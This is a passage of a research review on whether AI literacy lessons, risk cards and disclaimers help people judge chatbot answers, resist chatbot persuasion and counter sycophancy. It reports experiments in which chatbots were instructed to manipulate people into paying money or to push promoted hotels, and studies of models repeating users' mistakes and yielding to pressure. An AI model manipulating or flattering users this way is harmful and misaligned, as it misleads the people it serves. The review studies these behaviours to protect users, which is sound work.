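A long course doesn't necessarily make people better at judging answers either. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) followed students through a semester of teaching that used a language model. Their self-ratings of AI literacy rose on most parts of MAILS, but their scores on a standard critical-thinking test did not. Students most often used the model to validate their work rather than to think a problem through. The gains were strongest where students were given well-defined tasks to do with the model.

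That makes practice a more promising explanation than length, but practice can also backfire. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. An AI classifier gave them advice and highlighted the words it was based on. Some participants first practised on eight reviews, marking whether the AI was right and correcting its highlights, with feedback after each review. They then relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately.

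The AI was wrong on half the practice reviews, and seeing its weaknesses early may have made people underestimate it, according to He and colleagues. In France, pupils practised recognising a poor answer and deciding what to do about it. Other lessons, including a role-play tutorial and courses for doctors, also offer evidence on what practice can achieve.

The tests also differed in what pupils could do when they suspected a problem. French pupils could rewrite the prompt or ask another question and still use the chatbot's help, while Estonian pupils could only accept or reject the answer. The Estonian text included plenty of advice on prompting, but pupils couldn't apply it in the puzzles, so Puppart and Aru may have missed a benefit that would have appeared in ordinary use.

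The studies also measured different things. Clerc and colleagues did not count how often pupils accepted right and wrong answers, and the prompts that pupils rejected came from the researchers, not the chatbot. The French pupils could therefore have become better at asking questions but stayed just as likely to believe a wrong answer. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, found a similar distinction in a survey of 382 American students. AI literacy predicted how they relied on chatbots for writing, while their beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how much they relied on them. The survey can't show that literacy caused the difference, but it is a reason not to judge a lesson only by how often people accept advice.

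The results might not conflict. The Estonian estimates are compatible with a substantial fall in over-reliance, and the French study found no significant gain in telling good prompts from bad. The most plausible explanation is that practice helped French pupils recover from a poor start, while the Estonian text gave pupils doubts they couldn't act on. But the studies also differed in the pupils' ages, the subject and the delay before the test, so this is a guess.

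### Larger trials and Estonia's national programme

Estonia is now bringing AI into schools on a far larger scale than in either study. AI Leap, a national programme launched in 2025, planned to give 20,000 pupils and 4,700 teachers access to AI learning tools in its first phase, and to add 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers in 2026. According to Eurydice, the European network that reports on education systems, the programme is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year. Apolitical, a site for public servants, reports that the programme includes teacher training, an application built with OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers, and a study of whether these measures work. If that study records how pupils respond to right and wrong AI answers, it could show whether the pattern among Puppart and Aru's 36 pupils holds more widely.

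Most of the other recent school studies measure something else. *Using Generative AI Well* (Brenøe and Thieme, 2026) describes the largest, a Swiss trial planned to run until the end of 2028 with about 2,200 pupils in 74 schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, receive a 90-minute workshop on generative AI before their usual training in applying for apprenticeships. The researchers will compare the quality of pupils' applications, their performance in mock interviews and whether they find a place in further education. A pupil could do better on all three without becoming better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

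Chen (2026), in *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, describes a field experiment in middle schools with lessons on what AI can and cannot do. The experiment measures pupils' confidence with AI, anxiety about technology and sense of agency. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* reports on practice with chatbots in 11 secondary classrooms and measures how well pupils wrote prompts and how confident they felt. Better prompts may lead to better answers, but more confident pupils may check those answers less.

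*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in training for teachers, because most evaluations rely on self-reports, knowledge tests or interviews. The researchers trained 87 university educators and then studied what happened in practice, using more than 17,000 messages exchanged with the 214 chatbots the educators built.

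*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) comes closest to the question the Estonian study left open. The trial randomly assigned whole classes and tested TRACE, a form of step-by-step support that was gradually withdrawn. One of its two main outcomes is how appropriately pupils rely on AI advice after the support has gone, with every pupil seeing the same advice. Xiong registered the trial retrospectively, in August 2026, so it cannot be confirmed from the public record that this outcome was chosen before the results were known.

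## Learning how a model is trained, and resisting its persuasion

In the Estonian and French studies, the chatbot gave pupils some poor answers, but nobody had set it up to mislead them. A company or a fraudster can instruct a chatbot to sell something, win people over to a cause or talk them out of their money. Researchers can also use persuasion to test trust, because someone who claims to distrust AI may still do what a chatbot asks. People's responses to persuasion are harder to score than their answers to a maths puzzle, since there is no answer key for which requests they should refuse.

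*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning how developers train a language model helps people resist AI persuasion. In its tutorial, LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes, participants play the model and go through three stages of training. In each of nine tasks, they choose an output and see a score change in response. They can also ask an AI tutor questions.

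### Playing a model in training

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The participant sees an unfinished sentence and several possible next words, each with a probability, and picks the best one. The score at this stage is the "loss", a measure of how wrong the predictions are. It starts at 5 and falls most when the participant picks the best word. Later tasks use a gender stereotype and manipulative film dialogue to show that a model also learns bias and emotional pressure from its training text.

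In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of requests with suitable replies, and it learns to reply in the same way. The participant reads an example and chooses the response that matches it best. One example suggests that New York was once considered a US capital. The participant must then identify the capital of the United States, and "New York" counts as correct because a model that learns to match its examples will copy their mistakes. Copied mistakes are only one reason chatbots invent things. In another task, the participant learns from examples to produce a persuasive message about losing weight.

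The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. In LLMimic, the participant sees two replies with the reward model's ranking and earns a reward for choosing the higher-ranked one. That reply refuses a harmful request in one task and is persuasive in two others, for example by being tailored to the user's circumstances.

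Four of LLMimic's nine tasks deal with persuasion or manipulation, so besides teaching people how training works, it warns them that chatbots can manipulate. This combination makes its results harder to interpret.

### The charity, the swindler and the hotel

Fan and colleagues recruited American adults online in December 2025 and analysed the results for 274 of them. A random 141 had played LLMimic, while the other 133 had watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then rated their AI literacy and their trust in AI, and talked to one of three chatbots:

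- One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children.
- One had instructions to manipulate people into handing over money, for no cause at all. OpenAI devised this test, MakeMePay, to measure how manipulative its models could be.
- One helped people book a hotel in Manhattan and steered them towards hotels that the researchers had marked for promotion.

In the first two scenarios, participants had an imaginary $100 and decided after at least six turns of conversation whether to give any of it away.

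| | History video | LLMimic | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the charity | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) | −6.7 |
| Paid the malicious chatbot | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) | −6.2 |
| Chose the promoted hotel | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | −15.3 |
| All three | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) | −11.2 |

LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so they were 79 ÷ 54 = 1.46 after the video and 68 ÷ 73 = 0.93 after LLMimic, a ratio of 0.64. Adjusting for the scenario and participants' backgrounds lowered the ratio to 0.58, which is the 42% reduction. The share of people persuaded fell by much less, from about 59% to 48%, or roughly a fifth.

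The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99 (p = .045), so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. Simply comparing the two overall percentages gives a p-value of about .06. The effect was in the same direction in all three scenarios but was not significant in any of them.

Fan and colleagues told participants that no real money would change hands and asked them to behave as if it would. People give away imaginary money more easily than real money, so real appeals would probably succeed less often, and the lesson's effect might be larger or smaller. Participants also talked to the chatbot in the same session as the lesson, so it is unknown whether they would still have resisted it a month later. Because LLMimic is a game and the history lesson was a video, some of the effect may have come from taking an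 active part.

### Higher literacy scores and an equal fall in trust

People who had played LLMimic rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for those who hadn't. Fan and colleagues used ten statements based on MAILS, the self-rating scale by Carolus and colleagues. The biggest difference was on being able to explain how AI learns from data, which LLMimic covers. The next biggest was on being able to choose tools for programming an AI, which it doesn't cover, so some of the gain was probably confidence. Although LLMimic made people harder to persuade, scores hardly differed on the two statements about noticing and preventing AI's influence on everyday decisions.

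Trust fell in both groups, from 4.91 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale after the history video and from 5.13 to 4.70 after LLMimic. LLMimic did not reduce trust significantly more than the video did. The researchers think trust may have fallen because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. But they also reworded the question the second time, asking people to judge "based on my experience in this study so far", and this change could have lowered the scores by itself.

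### Why neither score explains the effect

LLMimic may have made people harder to persuade because they learned more about AI and trusted it less. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation with a mediation analysis of participants' AI literacy and trust scores.

| | Effect of LLMimic on the score | Link between the score and being persuaded | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated literacy | 0.271 | −0.036 | −0.010 |
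| Trust in AI | −0.009 | 0.042 | −0.000 |

Literacy scores accounted for about 7% of LLMimic's total effect on persuasion in this analysis (−0.138), and trust for practically none. LLMimic clearly raised literacy scores, but people with higher scores were barely less likely to be persuaded than others who had the same lesson. LLMimic hardly changed trust, and trust was hardly related to persuasion.

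This counts against the idea that AI literacy protects people by lowering their trust in AI generally, but knowledge and trust may still matter. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, so what people actually learned may have mattered even though their scores did not. The trust question was about AI systems in general, and people answered it before they met the persuasive chatbot. It would therefore miss well-calibrated trust, such as that of someone who still trusts AI with recipes but distrusts a chatbot that asks for $100. The total effect also narrowly missed statistical significance in this analysis (p = .053), so there was not much of an effect to explain.

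### Whether a short warning works as well

LLMimic may have worked mainly by alerting people to the possibility of manipulation. If so, a few sentences of warning might work as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, although it contained nothing about training. Their trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

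To weaken persuasion, a warning has to tell people something they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI, which almost everyone had realised anyway. When the label also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim, the shift was only 6.3 points. These participants were also more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. According to the theory of persuasion knowledge, which both teams draw on, people start to resist once they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

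The same theory could explain LLMimic's results, but Fan and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had recognised the chatbot's tactics. They also did not compare LLMimic with a simple warning that chatbots can manipulate people, so it remains unclear whether learning about training adds anything to such a warning.

In these experiments, persuasion fell but general trust did not clearly fall with it. Trust can also fall with no clear change in persuasion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot took their side. Labels warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The labels did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how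 willing they were to make amends. The difference between the effects on trust and influence is less clear than the title suggests, because people's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and the true fall could have been as large as 0.2. Still, a questionnaire about trust seems to be a poor guide to whether a chatbot can sway someone.

### More discerning, or only harder to persuade

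A discerning person would turn down the malicious chatbot and stay open to the charity. The share of people who gave to the charity exceeded the share who paid the malicious chatbot by 43.6 percentage points after the video and by 43.0 points after LLMimic. People who used LLMimic were a little less willing to pay in both cases, and no better at telling the two apart. Fan and colleagues accept that LLMimic may build a general resistance to persuasion, which would also make people less responsive to a chatbot that encourages them to exercise.

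They see more hopeful signs in the amounts. Among people who gave to the charity, the average was $72 after LLMimic and $63 after the video, while among those who paid the malicious chatbot it was $43 and $61. These averages leave out everyone who refused, and LLMimic may have changed who refused. Counting refusals as zero avoids this problem, and the pattern survives:

| Average per person, including refusals | History video | LLMimic |
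|---|---|---|
| Charity | $47 | $50 |
| Malicious chatbot | $20 | $11 |

This is the best evidence of discernment in the study, but only 22 people paid the malicious chatbot, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in that scenario were also instructed in writing to be cautious and not to give their money away easily, which may have reduced the additional effect of LLMimic.

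The hotel results are harder to interpret. People who had played LLMimic chose the promoted hotel less often, yet they rated the chatbot as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, compared with 5.31). Fan and colleagues count this scenario as ethical persuasion and take the ratings as another sign of discernment. But they had instructed the chatbot to push the promoted hotels and to encourage people to go over budget for them. One might expect people who had learned to notice such tactics to rate it lower. The "truthfulness" question was actually about whether people had enough information to decide. The LLMimic group spent longer with the hotel chatbot (9.5 minutes, compared with 7.0), so they may have found out more.

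Research on misinformation gives some reason to think lessons can improve discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with games and videos that prepare people for misleading news. The 37,025 participants became better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious of both, although an earlier analysis of two such games had found that they increased suspicion without improving discernment. The experiments could measure discernment because participants judged both kinds of news. Orchinik and Rand could not measure it, because everyone in their experiments talked to a chatbot instructed to change their mind. They leave to future work whether their warning would also make a chatbot less persuasive when it encourages people to do something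 good for them.

### How a user's wrong answer shapes the advice

A chatbot can also mislead people without being instructed to persuade them, by repeating their own mistakes. The model responds to the whole conversation so far, so its advice is more likely to include an answer the user has already proposed. Sycophancy can make this even more likely.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, isolated this effect by giving 14 openly available models about 42,000 factual questions. Each model saw every question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. All 14 were most accurate after a correct opinion and least accurate after an incorrect one. Models followed an opinion least when the user sounded unsure of it and most when the user wrote "we think". When the opinion was wrong, the "we think" wording cut average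 accuracy to 28%, 29 percentage points lower than with the question alone. In that version, the user also asked what "we" think the answer is, which was partly a request to repeat the user's view.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, looked for the same problem in real conversations. They gave 60 people with little experience of chatbots four imaginary survival situations. In each one, participants ranked items alone, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers scored the rankings from 0 to 1 by how well the top six items matched an expert list, with more weight on the highest places.

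On average, about two of the six items in a participant's first ranking did not belong there. The assistant recommended more wrong items to people who had started with more of them. A participant whose first ranking scored 0.1 higher received advice that scored about 0.05 higher, so the people who most needed help got the worst advice. Final rankings were also worse when the assistant repeated more of a participant's mistakes.

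Some of this overlap may occur because people and GPT-4o would make the same mistakes on a difficult problem even if the model never saw the person's ranking. Koyuturk and colleagues had no condition that would show how often this happens. Seo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model's answers to the same question with and without the opinion.

Users may not realise that they are influencing the advice they get. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working with a highly sycophantic chatbot mostly failed to notice how it affected them. One attributed poor results to having asked uninformed questions. Another rated a less sycophantic chatbot unreliable after it disagreed with their mistaken theory.

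### Training people to counter sycophancy

Halfway through their experiment, Koyuturk and colleagues showed everyone a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users. A second video then gave 28 people five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

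| | Effect of the sycophancy training, compared with general tips |
|---|---|
| Assistant repeats the user's wrong items anywhere in its ranking | No significant change (p = .712) |
| Assistant repeats them in the same positions | Odds about 74% lower (p = .010) |
| Accuracy of the user's final ranking | No significant change |

Suppose a user puts a compass second on a list for surviving in the desert, and the experts leave it out of their top six. Before the training, the assistant might also have put the compass second. Afterwards it might put it fifth, which matches the user's list less closely but is still bad advice. The paper's abstract calls the change a significant improvement in the advice, but the reported results do not include a gain in accuracy. Even the reduced mirroring is somewhat uncertain, because on a related measure the assistant already agreed more with the sycophancy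 group before the training, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of knowing about sycophancy, since both groups had heard about it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) explores this effect with simulated users who draw perfectly logical conclusions from what a chatbot tells them. Those who suspected sycophancy still sometimes became convinced of something false, but much less often than those who didn't. They quickly detected the sycophancy of a chatbot that agreed with nearly everything, but one that was only as sycophantic as they expected could still mislead them.

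Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analysed which of the five strategies people used. The training may have failed to improve the final rankings because participants ignored it, or because the strategies don't do enough. In a separate study, *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, and that turning a statement into a question reduces sycophancy. Anthropic advises users to use neutral wording and to start a new conversation, which removes the earlier answer from the text the model reads. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users had worked out several of these precautions for themselves.

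How much users need such training depends on the model, and GPT-4o is now an old one. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on engineering problems in which a student insisted that correct work was wrong. The best model stood by the correct work 98.5% of the time and the worst 46.5%. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) put eight recent models through longer conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, and the models gave way in 26% to 64% of them. A standing instruction to put accuracy first reduced this, from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, a far bigger change than Koyuturk and colleagues achieved by training users. The instruction also made the replies colder. In separate conversations about users' feelings and choices, GPT-6 Astra failed to respond to them properly 15.5% of the time, up from 0.9% without the instruction.

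## Warnings and short lessons about health answers

Short warnings made people harder to persuade in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, where the chatbot was usually instructed to argue against their views. Most chatbots that answer health questions have no such instructions, and many of their answers are right. A useful health warning therefore has to make people more careful where the risk is greatest without making them distrust everything else.

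People may not learn how far to rely on a chatbot just by using it. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned this only when they found out whether their own answers were right. Without that feedback, an AI adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about heartburn rarely gets clear feedback, because the heartburn may go away whether or not the advice was good.

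### Risk cards compared with a one-line disclaimer

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better than the short disclaimer that ChatGPT and similar products display. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read a series of cards about the risks of language models.

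Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, gave an example of a health conversation and pointed out what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user mentions starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Participants rated how important each card was and said whether they already knew the information.

Some people read general cards based on a 2021 list of risks from language models. Others read health-specific cards based on *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2024), which gathered the concerns of ten health professionals and ten members of the public. In one exchange that alarmed those participants, a user asked whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time. The chatbot replied that such relationships can change if both partners are committed, without mentioning the possibility of abuse. About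 half of the card readers also saw cards explaining why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities.

Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations about a prediabetes diagnosis, low mood, loneliness, a painful knee and healthy eating, with answers from GPT-5.2. Afterwards, they rated their trust in chatbots for health information using 11 statements. Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the disclaimer.

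| Comparison | Effect on trust (standard deviations) | Effect on confidence about when to use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the disclaimer | −0.45 (p < .001) | −0.14 (p = .227) |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | −0.26 (p = .021) | +0.06 (p = .689) |
| Cards with an explanation of causes, compared with cards without | −0.21 (p = .071) | −0.06 (p = .773) |

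The explanation of causes is the part most like a lesson on how chatbots work. Its effect on trust was not significant in the main analysis, but a secondary test gave p = .046, so it may have had a small effect. That effect could also have come from reading more cards. The health-specific cards described different risks from the general ones, so the health setting alone may not explain their larger effect.

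The group that saw only the disclaimer read nothing else before the conversations. The card readers had just rated the importance of one danger after another, which may have suggested that the researchers wanted them to be wary. Zhou and colleagues hid the purpose of the study to reduce this problem. They had no group without any warning, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer had any effect.

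### Why people trusted chatbots less but were no surer when to use them

Zhou and colleagues predicted that the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information, but average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07, so a worthwhile average gain is unlikely.

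The most likely reason is that the cards described dangers without telling people what to do about them. Zhou and colleagues point out that a warning about smoking implies an obvious action, quitting. A warning about chatbots doesn't, because people use the same chatbot to ask about a medicine, understand a test report and have company when they are lonely. In their written comments, many participants said they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One wrote only that AI could not be trusted.

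More confidence may not have been good, either. The researchers asked how sure people felt about their decisions but did not assess the decisions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of improving how people use a language model's answers, and found that confidence generally rose more when people had made the wrong choice about relying on the model.

Some card readers also picked up new misunderstandings about their data. One saw an example in which the chatbot mentioned the user's age and concluded that the chatbot was secretly collecting data. Another thought that AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. The overall trust score doesn't separate these fears from doubts about accuracy, because it includes willingness to give a chatbot one's name, address and phone number. But trust also fell on the questions about competence and following advice, so worries about data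 can't explain the whole result.

The cards affected some uses more than others. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for five kinds of task. The cards weakened their preference for the chatbot by about 0.3 standard deviations for medical questions and for help with managing a condition. They made little difference for emotional companionship (−0.07), the only task for which people preferred the chatbot to search whether or not they had read cards. This isn't surprising, since a list of web pages offers little companionship and someone who wants to feel heard may not care much about factual errors.

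Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust, but their experiment can't show that trust became better calibrated. Participants never had to decide whether an answer was right, and the researchers didn't have professionals check the answers. One answer advised a person with a painful knee to lead with the stronger leg on stairs, which is the usual advice for going up but not for coming down. A reader with better-calibrated trust might have questioned that detail and accepted the rest, while a merely suspicious reader would have trusted the whole answer less. The questionnaire would have recorded only the suspicious reader's lower trust, without showing that it was indiscriminate.

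### How AI literacy changed the effect of the cards

Before anyone saw the cards, Zhou and colleagues tested participants' AI literacy with two multiple-choice questions. The first was about how a language model generates text, and the right answer was that it predicts the next word. The second was about how to treat a model's information when writing an assignment. The right answer was that the information is not necessarily more trustworthy than internet sources and needs checking against other references.

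Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with lower scores trusted chatbots more and felt surer about when to use them. Tully and colleagues similarly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. However, part of the link between low scores and high trust comes from the test itself, because someone who believes that a model's answers are always more trustworthy than the internet will get the second question wrong and probably report high trust.

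The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, bringing their trust closer to that of people with high scores. The table gives rough estimates based on the average differences between the groups and the published interaction coefficients, which are assumed to be in scale points per right answer, as they appear to be.

| Literacy questions answered correctly | Effect of the cards on trust (points out of 5) | Effect of the cards on confidence (points out of 5) |
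|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The average effect on confidence was therefore small partly because the cards made some people less sure and others more sure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of AI to turn a warning into a decision. That is plausible, but low scorers' loss of confidence may also have been an improvement, since they had been the most certain despite knowing the least.

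These comparisons were exploratory. Zhou and colleagues report ten tests of whether personal characteristics changed the effects, and with that many tests, some significant results can arise by chance. After a standard correction for this, the result for literacy and confidence (p = .001) would remain significant, but the result for literacy and trust (p = .033) would not. People's self-reported familiarity with language models and how often they used them made no significant difference.

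### An Australian lesson on which questions to ask

A lesson can also tell people which questions to take elsewhere. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested two versions of such a lesson in late 2024 with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and did not have a university education. They randomly assigned the 592 people in the analysis to watch a 3-minute-40-second animation, look at seven images with the same content, or view an infographic about healthy eating.

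The lesson's public page, Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, recommends asking general questions, such as what a condition is or what a blood test measures. It advises against asking which treatment to use, what a particular test result means or whether symptoms need a doctor, because ChatGPT may not have enough information about the person. It also warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and can make up references.

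After the lesson, participants rated whether they would ask ChatGPT each of seven questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Ayre and colleagues classed four as lower-risk, including "What is gout?", and three as higher-risk, including whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout.

| | Healthy-eating infographic | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
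| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Difference between the two | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 3.14 | 3.7 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |

People who watched the animation were much less willing than the control group to ask each of the three higher-risk questions, but about as willing to ask the lower-risk ones. Calibration predicts this selective fall, whereas general suspicion would have reduced willingness to ask both kinds of question. The trial was large enough to make a substantial hidden fall for the lower-risk questions unlikely, as a rough 95% confidence interval for the animation's effect on them runs from −0.10 to +0.20 points.

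The animation also seems to have affected people who already trusted ChatGPT. In the control and image groups, people who started with high trust were more willing to ask higher-risk questions than people who started with low trust. Ayre and colleagues did not report this difference in the animation group. They found no sign that the lessons' effect on willingness to ask higher-risk questions depended on health literacy, although they measured health literacy with a single screening question.

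The animation had a larger effect than the images, but it may not be a better format. Participants had to stay on the animation's page for its full length but could leave the images after a minute, so the difference could have come from more time with the material.

A more serious doubt is whether people learned to judge questions or only to repeat a rule. The lesson sorted questions into ones to try and ones to avoid, and the outcome scale used the same words. The five knowledge questions also matched the lesson's main messages. Applying a rule to a new question is still useful, but real questions can be harder to sort. In Zhou and colleagues' first conversation, for example, the user asked what it meant that a blood test was slightly high and the doctor had mentioned prediabetes. That is partly a request for a definition, which the lesson encourages, and partly one for interpreting a result,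 which it discourages.

The trial can't show whether the rule itself was too strict or too lenient. ANZCTR's *Evaluating educational interventions to support safe use of ChatGPT for health* (2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists "appropriate use" of ChatGPT as the main outcome but does not define which uses are appropriate. Ayre and colleagues decided this using reviews that found chatbots less accurate on questions that depend on a patient's circumstances. They did not measure how accurately ChatGPT answered their seven questions. They wrote the lesson's messages between November 2023 and May 2024, and chatbots have improved since then, so some advice to avoid them may now discourage useful questions. But a missing medical history is still a problem even for an excellent model, unless the user provides it.

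The trial measured intentions right after the lesson, so it doesn't show what people asked later. A lower intention to ask ChatGPT whether symptoms need a doctor also doesn't show what people would do instead. They might be safer if they called a doctor, but not if they ignored the symptoms.

### A disclaimer about uncertain training data

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter message with 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation on the subject between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

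According to the supplement to *AI Talking Science*, people who saw the disclaimer rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.91 for those who didn't, and the credibility of its information at 4.62, compared with 4.79. Neither difference was statistically significant. The disclaimer did significantly lower ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, from 5.08 to 4.86, but by less than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

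Trustworthiness was much more strongly related to people's attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer. The effect size, measured as Cohen's f, was .55 for attitudes towards chatbots and .07 for the disclaimer. The researchers had set a minimum of .15. Attitudes towards nanoparticles in sunscreen and frequency of chatbot use each had an effect size of .28. Greussing and colleagues call these attitudes "prior", but participants reported them after reading the conversation, so someone who liked the answer may have reported a warmer attitude towards chatbots because of it.

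Many people hardly noticed the disclaimer or soon forgot it. More than half of participants (55%) failed a check of whether they remembered receiving information about ChatAI's data sources. Excluding them did not make the disclaimer's effect significant, so inattention does not fully explain the result. Greussing and colleagues also suggest that the disclaimer was too generic, since it did not identify any claim that might be wrong.

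The information in the conversation was accurate, so people were right to keep believing it after reading the disclaimer. This result is therefore not a failure to correct over-trust. An effective disclaimer would have made people doubt correct health information. The experiment didn't include an inaccurate conversation, so it can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped people reject a wrong answer.

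### What the three messages said and what researchers measured

| | Risk cards | Australian lesson | Training-data disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What can go wrong and, for some people, why | Which health questions to try or avoid, and why | The chatbot's data sources are unknown and may be poor |
| Main measures | Trust, and confidence about when to use a chatbot | Intention to ask lower-risk and higher-risk questions | Ratings of one chatbot and its information |
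| Result | Less trust but no more confidence | Lower intention to ask higher-risk questions only | No significant change in trustworthiness or credibility |
| Accuracy of the answers people read | Not checked | People read no answers | Correct |

The Australian lesson had the most promising result, probably because it taught people when to be careful, as Chiang and Yin's warning did. The German disclaimer gave no such guidance because it was about uncertain training data, which could be a reason to doubt any answer.

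How successful each message appeared also depended on what was measured. Trust fell by 0.33 points after the Australian images and by 0.59 after the animation, compared with 0.40 after the risk cards. These figures come from different questionnaires, so they aren't strictly comparable, but if only trust had been measured, the lesson and the cards would have looked much alike. Ayre and colleagues could detect a selective fall because they asked about two kinds of question. The risk cards may also have made people more selective, given the results for medical questions, but Zhou and colleagues did not sort their tasks by how well a chatbot performs them.

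### Disclaimers and wrong answers

Companies can keep a general disclaimer on the screen or have the model include a warning in its answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that warnings within answers to medical questions had fallen to about 1% of answers by 2025. A later evaluation, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, found them in 83% of 250 written answers about low back pain, but in only 28% of 50 answers to questions that included images. The two evaluations used different questions and models, so they don't establish that warnings have returned, but they do show that users can't depend on a warning appearing when an answer is risky.

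In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) looked at disclaimers alongside right and wrong health advice. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. People were fairly discerning without any lesson, although some of the wrong advice was easy to spot. Only 11% accepted an answer that told someone to ignore their heartburn because it is never dangerous, but 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration. Denecke and Gabarron classified the answers themselves, without having a clinician check them.

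The study found no consistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion, but its design could easily have hidden one. Six of the seven answers with disclaimers were accurate, compared with four of the eight without, and people have less reason to seek a second opinion about good advice. The wording of the disclaimers also varied between exchanges.

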